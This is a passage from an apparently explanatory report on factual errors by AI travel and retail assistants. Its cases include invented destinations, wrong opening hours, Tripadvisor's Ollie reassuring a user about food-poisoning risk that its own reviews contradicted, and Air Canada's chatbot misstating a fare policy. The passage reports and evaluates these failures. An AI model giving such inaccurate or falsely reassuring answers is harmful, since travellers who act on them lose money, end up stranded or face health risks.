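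Counting errors in whole itineraries raises the rate for the same reason. Travel News' *AI-generated itineraries lead travellers astray* reports that a British travel marketing agency asked ChatGPT for two-day plans for ten major cities and found at least one error in 90% of the plans. In 52%, ChatGPT scheduled a visit outside opening hours, such as breakfast at 8:00 in a Tokyo café that opens at 12:00. Ten itineraries can't produce a figure of 52%, so the agency must have requested several per city, but the article doesn't give the number. The high rate is plausible, since complete plans often fail in benchmarks too, but a marketing agency's count of errors by an older version of ChatGPT is weak evidence about today's assistants.

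### Three trips that went wrong

News reports can show that an error happened and what resulted, but not how common such errors are. Saueurs (2026), in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, recounts two cases the BBC reported in 2025. In the first, two tourists in Peru set off for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. They had reportedly paid about €140 to reach a remote rural road before a local guide overheard their plans and stopped them. Saueurs doesn't name the AI assistant involved or say whether it had access to a map or other records.

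In the second case, two travelers asked ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up a mountain in Japan. The ropeway they meant to take down was real, but ChatGPT had given them the wrong operating hours, and they were stuck at the top in the dark. It's unclear from the account whether ChatGPT had looked up a timetable. If it had answered from memory, the hours could have been correct once but out of date by then.

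Saueurs's main story is about Weldborough, a village in Tasmania that has no hot springs. In July 2025, a tour company's website listed "Weldborough Hot Springs" among the island's best hot springs. Visitors kept arriving, including a group of 24 drivers who had taken a detour. Ralphs (2026) reported the same case for CNN in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*.

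This error came from a website article, so no assistant could have looked up the springs when a traveler asked. The company had hired a marketing firm that used AI. Its owner said that staff normally reviewed every post before publication, but some had gone online by mistake while the owner was abroad. Neither report describes a database behind the article. The false entry appeared next to a real one, Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, which would have made it look more credible. A travel assistant that searched the web could have found the page and repeated the false entry, citing the page as its source.

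### Assistants that had records

In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organization that doesn't sell travel, put 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts gave overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. These scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were false.

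Most of the questions called for general advice rather than a choice between options in a database. Some errors would still matter to a traveler. Meta AI got the time limits and amounts for flight-delay compensation wrong. On another travel question, Copilot cited Which? but ignored its advice.

Which? later tested Tripadvisor's chat assistant, Ollie, which comes closer to recommending from records because it draws on the site's guest reviews. When Which? asked about the risk of food poisoning at a five-star hotel in Cape Verde, Ollie called it "quite unlikely" and praised the hotel's reputation for hygiene. In March 2026, the hotel's reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning. The reviews contradict Ollie's claim about the hotel's reputation, although, as Which? points out, 102 mentions don't mean that 102 guests fell ill.

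Tripadvisor told Which? that Ollie uses a selection of reviews, chosen for detail and recency and matched by language and context. The company also said it was looking into examples where the reviews did not match the intended property. Ollie seemed at times to mix up a London hotel with a different one. If it used reviews of another hotel, it could have summarized them accurately and still given a false answer.

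A different problem affects the AI summaries at the top of Tripadvisor's hotel pages, which described the same Cape Verde hotel as "spotless". The summaries report the themes that reviewers mention most often, so they may leave out a serious but relatively rare problem, as Tripadvisor acknowledged. If 100 of a hotel's 5,000 reviews reported illness, for example, that would be only 2%, and far more guests might praise the pool. Google's summary for the Cape Verde hotel did warn of possible illness, so the omission was avoidable.

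Tripadvisor rejects the premise of the investigation. It says users can easily open the underlying reviews and that its systems remove summaries for hotels with warnings about incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault. Which? presents selected examples and doesn't report how many hotels it checked, so its findings give no error rate.

The travel news site Skift tried a chatbot in the Hotels.com app in May 2025. According to Hospitality Today, the chatbot listed hotels with accurate prices and dates, and users could click through to book. But it offered a hotel in Manhattan to someone who had asked for Brooklyn. Access to the records evidently helped with prices and dates, but the model or the search behind it still failed to match the requested location. The consultancy Horwath HTL notes that the company has not disclosed which language model the chatbot uses.

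Customers left when Expedia Group's early chatbots gave generic answers that weren't grounded in the company's own data, inventory and rates, according to its chief product officer, Shilpa Ranganathan. PhocusWire reported her remarks in June 2026. She gave no figures, but her account is notable because Expedia, which owns Hotels.com, has a commercial interest in the technology.

OverSixty reported that Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, sometimes gave prices for everyday groceries that didn't match the chain's website, but got others right. Woolworths confirmed that it was looking into the problem. OverSixty didn't say whether Olive had access to the current prices. In an article on the case, the University of Sydney (2026) treats the wrong prices as a sign of a failure in development and oversight.

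Sometimes the company pays for such a mismatch instead of the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement fare after traveling. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, even though the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The case did not involve an agent that makes bookings for the user, and Skift (2026) wrote in March that no one had settled who pays when such agents make mistakes.
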